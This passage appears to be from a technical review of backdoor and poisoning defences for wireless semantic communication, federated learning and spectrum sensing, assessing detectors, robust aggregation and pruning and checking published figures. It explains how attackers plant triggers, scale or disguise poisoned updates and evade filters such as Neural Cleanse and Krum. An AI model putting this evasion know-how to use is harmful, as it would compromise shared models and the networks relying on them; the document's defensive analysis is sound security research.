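S = √((V − V̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (V − V̄))

The matrix Σ records how much the entries of trusted latent vectors vary and how they vary together. Dividing by it gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean images vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated entries have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 5 in the first entry gives a distance of 5, and the same deviation in the second gives 0.5.

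Wei and colleagues tried two thresholds for flagging an image as poisoned. The mean threshold is twice the average distance of the trusted images, and the maximum threshold is the largest of those distances. They set aside 10,000 MNIST images as the trusted set. In part of the remaining data, they added a watermark to images of the digit 4 and relabeled them as 1.

With the mean threshold and a stated poisoning ratio of 5 per cent, the detector found every poisoned image (100 per cent recall) and had an accuracy of 96.46 per cent. Its errors were therefore all clean images flagged by mistake. Among 1,000 images, it would flag the 50 poisoned images and about 35 clean ones, a precision of about 59 per cent.

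The detector's precision falls further when poisoning is rarer. Its 35 false alarms are 3.7 per cent of the 950 clean images. At the same false-alarm rate and a poisoning ratio of 1 per cent, it would flag 10 poisoned images and about 37 clean ones, a precision of 21 per cent. *Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks* (2026), an overview of methods for investigating compromised models, cites the detector's recall and accuracy as evidence that hidden backdoors can be found, but does not mention precision.

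### Poisoning ratios that do not add up

The results for the maximum threshold do not match the stated poisoning ratios. Wei and colleagues say that this threshold classifies all clean images correctly, so every error must be a missed poisoned image. At a recall of 79.54 per cent and a poisoned share of 5 per cent, the missed images make up 1.02 per cent of the data. The accuracy would then be 98.98 per cent, or lower if there were any false alarms, but they report 99.13 per cent.

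| Stated ratio | Recall | Reported accuracy | Highest possible accuracy at that ratio | Largest poisoned share that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79.54% | 99.13% | 98.98% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 78.6% | 98.28% | 97.86% | 8.0% |
| 20% | 79.15% | Above 97.68% | 95.83% | 11.1% |
| 30% | 79.1% | Above 97.68% | 93.73% | 11.1% |

The paper defines the ratio as the proportion of poisoned samples in the training data, which does not explain the gap. The choice of digit may explain part of it. Only about a tenth of MNIST's images are fours, so poisoning fours alone could not produce a share of 20 or 30 per cent unless the researchers repeated images or removed many of the other digits, and they mention doing neither. If the true share in the 5 per cent experiment was at most 4.3 per cent, the mean threshold's precision there was at most about 55 per cent.

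Wei and colleagues recommend a third threshold, the 98th percentile of the trusted distances, which kept recall at 100 per cent at every poisoning ratio. About 2 per cent of clean images should exceed it. At a true poisoning ratio of 5 per cent, that means 19 false alarms per 1,000 images and a precision of 72 per cent. But they picked this percentile after seeing how recall changed with the threshold, which a defender without labelled poisoned data cannot do. The best percentile could differ for another trigger.

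The mean threshold may also work poorly for longer latent vectors. If a latent vector has 200 normally distributed entries, as many as in the image system of Sagduyu and colleagues, nearly all clean images have distances between 12 and 16, with an average of about 14. A threshold of twice the average would be 28, so a trigger would have to roughly double a typical image's distance to reach it. A percentile threshold is safer because it adjusts to the spread of the distances.

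### Adding an autoencoder

In *Adaptive hybrid convolutional neural network-autoencoder framework for backdoor detection*, El Alami and Rawat (2025) combine distance from the clean mean with a second test that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. They train the autoencoder only on clean latent vectors, so it should rebuild clean vectors well and unfamiliar ones badly.

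For a latent vector s with reconstruction ŝ, and a clean mean μ, the detector computes

D = ‖s − μ‖ and R = ‖s − ŝ‖²

It flags the sample if either value exceeds its threshold, which is the average of that value over clean samples plus λ standard deviations. El Alami and Rawat call the thresholds adaptive because they depend on the clean data, although λ stays fixed during use. They choose λ by cross-validation to balance missed attacks against false alarms. A defender needs known poisoned examples to count missed attacks, as with the SVM.

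They also say that flagging a sample when either test is positive minimises false positives, but this rule cannot produce fewer false positives than either test alone. If each test independently flagged 2 per cent of clean samples, the combination would flag almost 4 per cent.

At a stated poisoning ratio of 3 per cent, El Alami and Rawat report these results:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate |
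|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% | 94.3% | 93.7% | 5.1% |

If these are detection results, the test data cannot have been 3 per cent poisoned. If 30 of 1,000 test samples were poisoned, the detector would find about 29 of them on MNIST and raise about one false alarm, giving an accuracy of 99.8 per cent. The reported figures fit a test set about 31 per cent poisoned for MNIST and 38 per cent for CIFAR-10. The 3 per cent may describe only the training data. With the same recall and false-alarm rates, precision on data that were 3 per cent poisoned would be about 67 per cent for MNIST and 45 per cent for CIFAR-10.

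The low attack success rates are also hard to credit to the detector. On MNIST, the rate was only 3.0 per cent for a plain convolutional network, which El Alami and Rawat describe as having no dedicated mechanism for filtering poisoned patterns, and the detector lowered it to 2.2 per cent. Either the attack barely worked even without the detector, or the reported rates do not follow the paper's own definition of attack success, which is the usual one.

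### Triggers that barely move the latent vector

There are no published results for either semantic-system detector on triggers of different strengths, but a calculation gives some idea of how distance scores would behave. Suppose again that the latent vector has 200 entries and that clean vectors are normally distributed. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a clean image then averages 200, with a standard deviation of 20. A trigger that shifts the latent vector by two standard deviations in one direction raises the average only to 204. The 98th-percentile threshold would flag about 3 per cent of the triggered images, compared with 2 per cent of clean ones.

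A defender who knew the direction of the shift could measure each vector only along that direction, and would catch nearly half of the triggered images at the same false-alarm rate. The full distance catches far fewer because it adds the ordinary variation in the other 199 directions.

The other scores have similar limits. With a cut-off of 2, MAD scoring flags about 16 per cent of the poisoned samples and 5 per cent of the clean ones if a trigger moves a single activation by one standard deviation. K-means may split the samples by a larger natural difference, such as signal strength or brightness. The autoencoder helps only if the shifted vector is unlike the vectors it has learned to rebuild.

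*SCR*, a method for image classifiers, estimates the direction of the shift from the suspect data. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, train a classifier on these data and collect about 30 trusted images per class. For each suspect image with feature vector h, the method finds the weighted average of trusted feature vectors from the same class that comes closest to h. It then subtracts this average:

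r = h − Σ αⱼhⱼ, with αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ αⱼ = 1

The remainder r should contain less of the ordinary variation between, for example, two photographs of dogs. The method looks for a shift that many remainders in a class share and checks whether it is unusually large compared with the shifts in other classes. If so, it scores each image in the class by how far its remainder extends in the direction of the shared shift.

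Across twelve attacks on three image collections, SCR detected an average of more than 99.5 per cent of poisoned images in each collection and flagged fewer than 2 per cent of clean ones. Each of the eight other detectors failed on at least one attack in every collection. Replacing SCR's fitted average with the plain class mean lowered detection to 91, 77 and 44 per cent in the three collections. Scoring by the length of the remainder instead of its direction lowered detection to 70, 16 and 25 per cent. Wei and colleagues' detector uses both weaker choices, a fixed mean and a total distance, and its mean covers all digits instead of one class.

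SCR's precision can also be low. For one attack that poisoned 1 per cent of CIFAR-10's training images, the method caught 98.2 per cent of the 500 poisoned images but also flagged about 500 clean ones. These false alarms did little harm when the researchers deleted every flagged image and retrained. The average attack success rate fell below 1 per cent, and overall accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of that of a model trained on clean data. False alarms would matter more if an operator banned users for uploading flagged images.

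Nobody has reported testing SCR on radio signals, and its comparison between classes would fail for the 2019 classifier, which has only two modulation schemes. SCR scores each class by how far its shift lies from the median shift, divided by the median absolute deviation (MAD) across classes. With two classes, the median lies halfway between the two shifts, so the larger shift always scores exactly 1 and never reaches the alarm threshold of 10. The comparison could work with 11 modulation schemes.

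SemBugger, the semantic attack with four trigger strengths, may be easier to detect with the backdoored encoder than with a clean one. Yang and colleagues train the backdoored encoder to keep the latent vectors of clean and triggered images apart, so a distance test that uses this encoder might catch the triggered images. Wei and colleagues' detector uses a clean encoder without this training. Since the triggered images look much like the originals, a clean encoder may give them nearly the same latent vectors.

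### Image reconstruction and repeated targets

Activation clustering relies on class labels, which makes it poorly suited to image reconstruction. A classifier learns to give all samples with the same label similar activations, so a poisoned minority within that label can stand out. A reconstruction network has to preserve the differences between images, even between two pictures of the same kind of object. Wan and colleagues conclude that clustering by label is inapplicable to a task with continuous outputs. Even if a defender sorted the images by label, as some reconstruction datasets allow, each group would vary widely for legitimate reasons, and splitting it in two might only separate dark pictures from bright ones.

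Zhou and colleagues try to avoid this problem by clustering images according to how they respond to changes in the encoder. They switch off more and more of its filters and record the relative change in each image's latent vector:

c = ‖v_new − v_old‖ / ‖v_old‖

One screening method treats the 2 per cent of sampled images with the largest changes as probably poisoned and the 2 per cent with the smallest as probably clean. It then fits k-means to these two groups and uses it to sort the rest. The method needs no class labels or known poisoned examples. It identified poisoned images well at low poisoning ratios and less well at high ones. At a ratio of 1 per cent, however, at least half of the images in the "probably poisoned" group must be clean.

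A simpler check is to search the receiver's training data for the target image that BASS repeats there. Zhou and colleagues suggest flagging any pair of images whose similarity exceeds a threshold, but they describe this idea in two sentences and do not test it. Exact copies are easy to find by computing a short fingerprint, called a hash, of each image and counting repeats in a single pass.

Near-identical copies take more work to find, because 60,000 images form about 1.8 billion pairs to compare. A similarity threshold could also flag clean images, since two handwritten 1s can look almost the same and a fixed traffic camera records the same empty road thousands of times. The size of a group of matching images is therefore better evidence of poisoning than a single matching pair.

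If the defender can compare the data at both ends, the inputs provide stronger evidence. The camera's thousands of similar target images are paired with similar inputs, whereas the attacker's copies are paired with unrelated ones. The defender can even skip the search for repeats and compare each input with its target, since the two should be the same picture. Zhou and colleagues propose a training scheme that keeps both sets of images at the transmitter to stop an attacker from altering them separately. The receiver runs its layers on the incoming signal and sends the activations back to the transmitter, which computes the error. The scheme assumes an ideal return channel.

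An attacker can make the search for repeats harder by using a different picture of a 5 for each poisoned sample. A decoder trained to minimise squared error would then learn to output something close to an average 5, which would be blurrier but probably still legible. Comparing inputs directly with targets would still detect the mismatch. Neither check helps against attacks that change only a label, because the target image stays correct.

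### When the source images are untouched

CT-BA replaces some of the training targets but leaves the source images unchanged. The encoder runs before the channel, so its activations and latent vector for a given image are the same whichever channel follows. MAD scoring, clustering, SCR and Wei and colleagues' distance test therefore have no difference to detect at the encoder. With the mean threshold, the distance test would flag about 4 per cent of the affected images, the same as its false-alarm rate.

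Wei and colleagues also describe a version of their test that encodes the reconstructed image instead of the original. Under CT-BA, every triggered transmission produces nearly the same picture, so this version would flag almost all of these transmissions or almost none. If the attacker chose the kind of photograph the system normally carries, its latent vector would probably look ordinary too.

El Alami and Rawat's detector runs at the receiver, after the channel has affected the latent vector. They assume a neutral channel and do not test the detector without that assumption. A noise trigger would probably raise both of the detector's scores, but so would the same noise in a clean system. The detector would mainly indicate poor reception, and raising its thresholds to tolerate noise could let ordinary triggers through.

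Anyone who recorded every target image during training could still detect CT-BA from the replaced targets. Checking only the stored dataset could miss the attack, because the training program can replace the targets as it forms each batch and leave the files unchanged. In Wan and colleagues' scenario, the victim receives only the finished model and has no training data to screen.

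## Poisoned contributions to shared training and spectrum sensing

Only an operator who holds the training data can screen it. In federated learning and cooperative spectrum sensing, the server receives only model weights or sensing reports, so it has to check them without access to the underlying signals.

### How one update moves the average

The standard way to combine the weights is federated averaging:

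w_new = Σ (Dₖ/D)·wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of weights from device k, Dₖ is the number of training samples it reports, and D is the total over all devices. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning Based Signal Classifiers* (Wang, Sahay and colleagues, 2023) models an attacker that multiplies its weights by a factor α before sending them. The attacker could also exaggerate Dₖ. If four honest devices report 1,000 samples each and the attacker claims 10,000, the attacker's weights make up 71 per cent of the average.

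Suppose five devices with equal amounts of data propose changes to a single weight. The four honest devices propose 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and the attacker proposes −1. The average is 0.66, which is still positive, like the honest changes. If the attacker multiplies its change by ten and sends −10, the average falls to −1.14.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of extreme values. Pham, Dayaratne and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks*, describe three such rules:

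- The median takes the middle value of each weight, here 1.0.
- The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values before averaging. Dropping one at each end leaves 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1, with a mean of 0.97.
- Krum compares whole updates and selects the one closest to its nearest neighbours. With a single weight, it would choose 1.0.

These rules limit the attacker's influence but do not remove it. Without the attacker, both the median and the trimmed mean would have been 1.05. Sending 0.8 instead of −10 would have had the same effect on both, and nobody could have told 0.8 from an honest value. Such small shifts can add up over many rounds.

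### Rounds with a malicious majority

All three rules need honest devices to be in the majority. Large networks choose only some devices for each round, so attackers can hold a majority in a round even when they are a minority overall. Pham and colleagues simulated 100 devices, 30 of them malicious, and selected ten at random per round. The chance of selecting a majority of attackers, six or more, is about 3.9 per cent per round, so it is almost certain to happen at least once in 100 rounds. When it did, the accuracy of models trained with the median and the trimmed mean dropped sharply.

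*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) proposes that the server add synthetic updates before applying the median or trimmed mean. ("Byzantine" participants may send anything.) If six of ten updates came from attackers, adding four good synthetic ones would make the malicious updates a minority, six out of 14. The server would have to make the synthetic updates resemble honest ones, which is difficult if it does not know which received updates are honest.

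A server with some trusted data can defend against poisoned updates without an honest majority of devices. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only an honest server and one honest device. The method outperformed the median, the trimmed mean and Krum on three image datasets when attackers flipped labels, reversed the sign of their updates or added noise.

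### Testing updates on the server's own data

In *Trustworthy Semantic Communication for Vehicular Networks* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the server runs each vehicle's encoder and decoder on a set of test images. It scores the reconstructions by SSIM, clusters the scores, discards the updates that look poisoned, and gives better-scoring vehicles more weight in the average. The table shows the average SSIM on MNIST with ten vehicles. An untargeted attack damages all images, while a targeted attack damages only certain categories.

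| Share of attackers | Plain averaging, untargeted attack | Plain averaging, targeted attack | Filtered, either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.564 | 0.810 | 0.819 |
| 30% | 0.212 | 0.783 | 0.818 |
| 50% | 0.117 | 0.758 | 0.813 |

The filtered scores are identical for both attacks, as expected if the filter removed every attacker and the remaining vehicles trained in the same way. The average SSIM also understates targeted damage. With half the vehicles malicious, plain averaging lowers it by only 0.055, but if all of that loss fell on one of the ten digits, that digit's SSIM would drop to about 0.26. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that a few participants with mislabelled data can do serious harm, largely confined to the classes they target.

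In spectrum sensing, Pham and colleagues found that narrow attacks are also harder to filter out. In their defence, SSVax, the server simulates an attack on 200 of its own labelled samples, for example by training a copy of the model on flipped labels. It uses the resulting malicious updates as fixed cluster centres and discards any device's update that is closer to one of them than to the remaining group. SSVax caught every malicious update when attackers falsified the labels of all channels, even when 70 per cent of devices were malicious. The next table shows the share of malicious updates it missed when attackers flipped labels on only some of 16 channels.

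| Channels attacked | 50% of devices malicious | 30% malicious | 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 2% | 14% | 24% |
| 2 | 89% | 77% | 45% |
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 43% |

A device that falsifies data for one channel still trains correctly on the other 15, so its update looks mostly normal. Pham and colleagues had more success when they clustered the models by their accuracy on each channel. With two channels under attack, this version removed all malicious updates, but only after about 50 of the 100 training rounds. SSVax also depends on the simulated attack resembling the real one.

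### Learning the attacks in advance: DPAD-MUSC

Peng, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Based Data Poisoning Attacks Defense*, search for strong attacks automatically instead of choosing them by hand. Their framework, DPAD-MUSC, is for image transmission systems in which many devices jointly train one semantic decoder without sharing their data. It works in three stages:

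1. For each type of attack, reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) looks for a policy that does as much damage as possible while avoiding detection.
2. A generator network produces poisoned samples that follow this policy. It learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its samples from real ones.
3. A detector trains with the generated samples, then keeps the contributions it classes as poisoned out of the shared model's training.

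The learned policies reduced the model's accuracy more and evaded detection more often. In tests on three image datasets over a channel with Gaussian noise, the shared model classified images more accurately with the detector than with any of five earlier defences. Missed attacks and wrongly excluded honest contributions both affect final accuracy, so it does not show how often the detector makes either mistake. Gaussian noise is also a mild test, because in a real network some devices have much worse channels than others.

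### Honest devices that look like attackers

Wang and colleagues study this problem in modulation classifiers. Radios differ in hardware quality, the modulation schemes they receive and their SNR, so a device that trains on noisy recordings may send weights that are far from the average and perform badly on the server's test data, just as a poisoned device might. Excluding honest devices also gives attackers more influence. If three of ten devices are malicious and the filter removes three noisy honest ones instead, the attackers' share rises from 30 to 43 per cent.

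In their experiments, attackers add gradient-based disturbances to their own training signals but keep the correct labels. The defence, USD-FL, runs every device's model on a small reserve dataset and measures how much the raw output scores differ between each pair of devices. It then excludes any device whose accuracy on the reserve data falls below

threshold = ξ − γ, with γ = A·log(B·ζ)

where ξ is the accuracy of the previous shared model, ζ is the average difference between devices, and A and B are constants. The server keeps γ between fixed limits. Excluded devices still receive the new shared model, so an honest device can rejoin in a later round.

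USD-FL reached an accuracy of 74.1 per cent when devices had similar data and 62.5 per cent when their data differed. Existing defences reached 52.1 and 39.2 per cent respectively without being given the number of attackers or the attack's start time. With that information, they still trailed USD-FL by at least 6 per cent.

If A is positive, attackers can lower the threshold, because they also increase the differences between devices. Suppose ξ is 70 per cent and γ is 10 points, so the threshold is 60 per cent. A device with 58 per cent accuracy fails. If the attack raises γ to 15 points, the threshold drops to 55 per cent and the same device passes. The upper limit on γ restricts this effect. A version for changing networks also lowers the threshold for newcomers, which an attacker could exploit by leaving and rejoining under new identities.

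A cruder accuracy check can exclude nearly all honest devices. *AntiFLipper* (2025) describes image classification tests in which 20 honest devices held very different mixes of classes. A filter based on how accurately the shared model predicted each device's labels excluded 18.3 of them on average. AntiFLipper excluded none, because it estimates the shared model's accuracy on each class and accounts for each device's mix of classes.

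Suppose the shared model correctly classifies 95 per cent of QPSK signals and 60 per cent of signals from a harder scheme. A device that receives 90 per cent QPSK signals should see 91.5 per cent accuracy, and one that receives 10 per cent should see 63.5 per cent, though both are behaving normally. Correcting for the mix of signals would not help a device with a poor antenna, whose accuracy is low for every scheme.

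### Why averaging may not remove a backdoor

The tests above look for models that perform badly on ordinary inputs, so a device could add a backdoor and still pass them.

Averaging weakens the backdoor. If one of ten equally weighted devices sends a backdoored update without scaling it, the shared model receives only a tenth of the change. Later honest training may weaken it further, but honest data contain no trigger, so training on them does not directly correct the model's response to it. After 50 rounds, 8 per cent of the planted change is left if each round preserves 95 per cent of it, and 78 per cent is left if each round preserves 99.5 per cent. An attacker who takes part in every round can also keep rebuilding the backdoor. Even if each round preserves only 95 per cent, adding a tenth of the full change each time would produce about 80 per cent of it after ten rounds.

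*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, cites findings that fixed triggers often fail under federated training, but it also describes an attack called Chameleon whose backdoor keeps working after the attackers stop taking part. Meng and colleagues describe attacks that split one trigger into parts and give each part to a different malicious device.

Robust aggregation does not reliably solve the problem either. The attack in *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses natural features such as sunglasses as triggers and adds a training penalty that keeps malicious updates close to honest ones. It had high success rates against plain averaging, the trimmed mean, a version of Krum and two newer filters, while maintaining accuracy on ordinary images. The experiments used faces and traffic signs, so they do not show how well a radio trigger would survive.

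### False reports in cooperative sensing

Attacks on shared decisions are older than federated learning. In cooperative spectrum sensing, a fusion centre combines the receivers' reports, often by majority vote, to decide whether a licensed user is transmitting. In an attack called spectrum sensing data falsification, an attacker sends false reports. It might always report "busy" to keep a channel free for itself, or "idle" to cause collisions.

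If seven independent receivers are each right 90 per cent of the time, their majority vote is wrong in 0.3 per cent of cases. If attackers who know the true state make two of the receivers always report the opposite, the error rate rises to 8 per cent, and with three such receivers it is 34 per cent. Unlike a poisoned model update, a false report affects one decision and does not change the model's weights, unless the network later trains on it.

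Shi, Erpek and colleagues (2019), in *Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning*, mention earlier defences that assign trust to each receiver. If the trust score is the share of reports that agree with the group, an honest receiver with poor reception can score as low as a malicious one. Suppose the channel is busy 80 per cent of the time and a receiver in a basement misses half of those transmissions. It agrees with an accurate group 60 per cent of the time, the same as a receiver with perfect reception that falsifies 40 per cent of its reports. Excluding every receiver that disagrees would also defeat the purpose of cooperation, which is to combine observations from places with different reception.

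Research on both attacks and defenses has continued. *When Attackers Meet AI* (2019) studies learned attacks, and *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (2025) covers networks that use controllable reflecting surfaces.

### Jamming while devices collect data

An attacker can also falsify what an honest receiver measures. In simulations by Shi and colleagues, a transmitter fed its ten latest power readings to a neural network and transmitted when the network predicted an idle channel. The attacker trained its own network to predict when a transmission would succeed, using the acknowledgements it overheard. The attacker then transmitted briefly during the sensing period to make the idle channel look busy. The transmitter's successful use of idle slots fell from 98.96 to 3.13 per cent. This attack takes much less energy than jamming the data transmission and is harder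 to notice.

As a defence, Shi and colleagues suggest that the transmitter deliberately make some wrong decisions, so that the attacker learns from misleading acknowledgements. Each wrong decision wastes an idle slot or risks a collision.

Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks*, study jamming that corrupts a transmitter's spectrum-sensing readings. Despite the paper's title, this is an evasion attack as long as the transmitter uses the readings only for its current decision. They point out that the same jamming becomes a poisoning attack if the transmitter later retrains on the readings.

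Retraining is especially vulnerable when the labels also come from the received signal. In Pham and colleagues' system, devices label their own recordings with the shared model, then change "idle" to "busy" for the recordings with the most energy. A jammer that transmits on idle channels could therefore create false labels without access to any device. Every uncompromised device near the jammer would then send a poisoned update, and these devices might form a majority. Pham and colleagues leave the effect of jammers to future research.

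### Training one link from the transmitter's side

When only one transmitter and one receiver train together, the operator can prevent some tampering by moving the data. BASS, the attack that makes a receiver reconstruct a false picture, depends on the two ends storing their training images separately. The scheme that Zhou and colleagues propose against it keeps both sets at the transmitter and uses a U-shaped training process, which starts and ends there:

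1. The transmitter runs the encoder, the first k layers of the network, and sends the output over the radio channel.
2. The receiver runs the next m layers on the signal it receives.
3. The receiver sends the output of layer k + m back to the transmitter.
4. The transmitter runs the remaining layers, compares the result with the target image, and calculates the gradients.
5. The transmitter sends the receiver the gradients it needs to update its layers.

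An attacker with access only to the receiver's storage no longer has any target images to replace. For plain image reconstruction, the transmitter could use each input as its own target, so the network would only learn to reproduce a square drawn on the input. An attacker who controls the transmitter can still change inputs and targets together, unless the training code requires each target to match its input. Zhou and colleagues report no experiment on the scheme.

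They assume that the return channel in step 3 is ideal. Noise there would change the activations after they leave the receiver, so the transmitter would calculate gradients for values the receiver never produced. An ordinary digital link with error correction and authentication could come close to this ideal, but the traffic may be heavy. If layer k + m produced 16 feature maps of 32 by 32 values, training on 50,000 images for the 120 passes Zhou and colleagues used would send about 390 gigabytes over the return channel at 32 bits per value. The gradients sent to the receiver would add about as much again. After training, the receiver also needs the final layers to reconstruct images on its own, and transferring those weights gives an attacker another opportunity to tamper with the model.

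## Examining and repairing a trained model

Someone who downloads a trained encoder and decoder, or buys them from a training service, may receive the weights without the training data. They can still run the networks on chosen inputs, compute gradients through them and change the weights. Yang and colleagues list the main defences that work on the model itself: searching for the trigger, removing neurons, and briefly retraining on clean data.

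### Reconstructing a trigger

Neural Cleanse, which both of Salmi and Bogucka's attacks evaded, looks for a small change that sends images of every class to the same label. For each class t, the defender searches for a mask m and a pattern p. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the image there:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

The defender leaves the classifier's weights alone and adjusts m and p by gradient descent to minimise

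CE(f(x′), t) + λ·Σ|mᵢ|

averaged over a set of clean images. The cross-entropy CE falls as the classifier f assigns more of the stamped images to class t, and the second term keeps the mask small. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) runs 300 steps per class, stops early if the average confidence in t reaches 99 per cent, and adds a small penalty that favours smooth masks.

In a clean classifier, a mask that works on every image usually has to be large. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so the mask for the attacker's class can be much smaller. Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes of 9, 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 85 and 90 pixels. The median is 73.5 and the median absolute deviation is 7.5, so the smallest mask has an anomaly index of 64.5/(1.4826 × 7.5), or about 5.8, well above the usual alarm threshold of 2.

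*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) mistakenly states that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95 per cent likely to contain a backdoor. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu made much the same mistake about single recordings. If the ten mask sizes of a clean model were independent and normally distributed, about a fifth of clean models would have at least one mask small enough to push the index above 2. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) found very high false-alarm rates in some cases with this threshold. With only two classes, the index is always 0.67, so the method fails on the 2019 wireless classifier, as SCR would.

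The search can also fail to find the real trigger. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that it can get stuck in a poor solution, and sometimes finds a pattern that works almost perfectly for a class nobody has attacked. On CIFAR-10, one reconstructed "trigger" looked like an aeroplane, so the classifier answered "aeroplane". Repeating the search from several starting points helps it avoid poor solutions, but not these false triggers. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) tests a backdoor that responds only to a combination of features. A search restricted to small masks found no pattern that activated it.

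A mask and pattern describe a fixed trigger, but radio triggers such as phase rotation and amplifier clipping change each I/Q sample by an amount that depends on the sample. This may be why Salmi and Bogucka's amplifier trigger had an anomaly index of only about 1.

If the search succeeds, the defender can use the reconstructed trigger to repair the model. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes stamping the trigger on held-out images, keeping their correct labels, and continuing to train the model on them, which is called fine-tuning. Unlike fine-tuning on clean images alone, this directly corrects the model's response to the trigger.

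### Searching without class labels

A network that reconstructs images has no list of classes to try, and the attacker's target could be any picture. Zhou and colleagues, who designed BASS, therefore replace the class label with a comparison between two stamped images. If a trigger makes the system output the same 5 for every image, the encoder should give a stamped cat and a stamped ship similar latent vectors. The defender looks for the small stamp that brings such vectors closest together:

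minimise Σ ‖E(x′ₖ) − E(x′ⱼ)‖² + λ·‖m‖

Here E is the encoder, x′ₖ and x′ⱼ are two different images with the same stamp, and the sum covers all pairs. The search doesn't need labels or knowledge of the target picture.

The formula above differs from the published one, in which Zhou and colleagues penalise a large m but define m as the share of the original image that remains. The best solution to the published formula would be to replace every image entirely with the pattern, which makes all the latent vectors identical and reduces the penalty to zero. They write that they want to overwrite as little as possible, so the formula here penalises the overwritten share instead.

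The paper shows an MNIST example in which the reconstructed trigger activated the backdoor, but it gives no success rate and no rule for deciding whether a model has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse compares mask sizes across classes, which has no equivalent in a reconstruction system. The defender could instead stamp the candidate trigger on a varied set of images. If a small trigger makes the model output the same clear picture for all of them, that is strong evidence of a backdoor.

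The method also assumes that the encoder discards the original image. An attacker could instead leave the latent vectors different and have the decoder map them all to the target. A buyer with both networks could cover both cases by comparing the decoder's outputs for the stamped images. A fixed stamp is also a poor match for SemBugger, whose trigger differs from image to image.

### Pruning the encoder

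Pruning removes parts of a network that contribute little to its normal use. In the convolutional encoders that Zhou and colleagues study, each filter produces a feature map, a grid of values showing where in the image the filter responds. Some filters may respond strongly to the trigger and weakly to everything else.

To choose which filters to remove, the defender runs 2,000 sampled training images through the encoder, adds up the absolute values in each feature map, and takes the median over the images. The defender removes the filters with the lowest medians first. The median works better than the mean because a few poisoned images barely affect it. If a filter gives 0.1 for 1,900 clean images and 10 for 100 poisoned ones, its mean is about 0.6 but its median is still 0.1. The ranking relies on fewer than half of the images being poisoned.

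The procedure then has three steps:

1. The defender prunes a growing share of the filters in the second to fourth layers. The first layer stays intact, because pruning it would do too much damage, and so does the decoder.
2. The defender records how far each image's latent vector moves at each pruning ratio. At the ratio where these movements differ most between images, the defender uses them to pick out probably poisoned images with k-means, as in Zhou and colleagues' data screening.
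3. The defender plots the average movement of the probably poisoned images against the pruning ratio and stops at the bend in the curve.

The curve bends because the latent vectors of poisoned images move quickly while the backdoor is breaking down and slowly once it has gone. To find the bend, Zhou and colleagues smooth the curve, rescale both axes to run from 0 to 1, and choose the point where the curve is highest above the diagonal. Suppose the average movement is 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 at pruning ratios of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. The rescaled ratios are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the curve is 0, 0.15, 0.3, 0.15 and 0 above the diagonal. The gap is largest at a pruning ratio of 20 per cent, so the defender stops there.

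For this method, Zhou and colleagues assume that the defender controls training and has the full dataset, including the poisoned images, but does not know which ones are poisoned. Someone who buys the trained model and has only a few clean images could still rank the filters, but would have no poisoned images for deciding where in the ranking to stop. The buyer might create some by stamping a reconstructed trigger on the clean images, but Zhou and colleagues do not test this combination.

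### Blocking a trigger and recovering the image

Pruning lowered performance on clean images by 2.224 per cent on MNIST and 2.148 per cent on CIFAR-10. The reconstruction of poisoned images recovered to 67.791 per cent on MNIST and 99.979 per cent on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues describe the backdoor as eliminated in both cases, but the receiver's reconstructions recovered much less fully on MNIST.

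A repair disables a trigger if the receiver no longer outputs the attacker's picture. It recovers the image if the receiver outputs what the camera captured, apart from the attacker's square. A repair that only disables the trigger may leave a blur or another wrong picture, so anyone who can add the trigger can still stop images from getting through. This is less dangerous than a convincing false picture, because the receiver can detect the damage and request the image again. But the resent image arrives too late for a vehicle that needs it at once.

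Recovery was almost complete on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. The paper does not state what its percentages refer to, so the quality of the recovered MNIST digits is hard to judge. If the percentages are shares of a normal PSNR of about 26 dB, the recovered digits had a PSNR of 17.6 dB, with about seven times the normal squared error. The loss on clean images would be about 0.6 dB, or 14 per cent more squared error.

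The target, a handwritten 5 in both experiments, may explain the difference. The MNIST encoder also needs to represent genuine 5s, so the backdoor probably shares filters with normal operation. A CIFAR-10 encoder does not otherwise need to represent handwritten digits, which would make the backdoor's filters easier to remove without damaging the rest of the encoder.

### Why CT-BA survives compression

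Wan and colleagues tested whether CT-BA, their channel-triggered backdoor, would survive the compression that engineers use to fit a model onto a small device. They zeroed up to 40 per cent of the weights, smallest first, and stored the rest as 8-bit integers. The attack success rate stayed near 100 per cent on ImageNet. The PSNR of the target picture fell as they zeroed more weights, but a classifier still recognised the picture.

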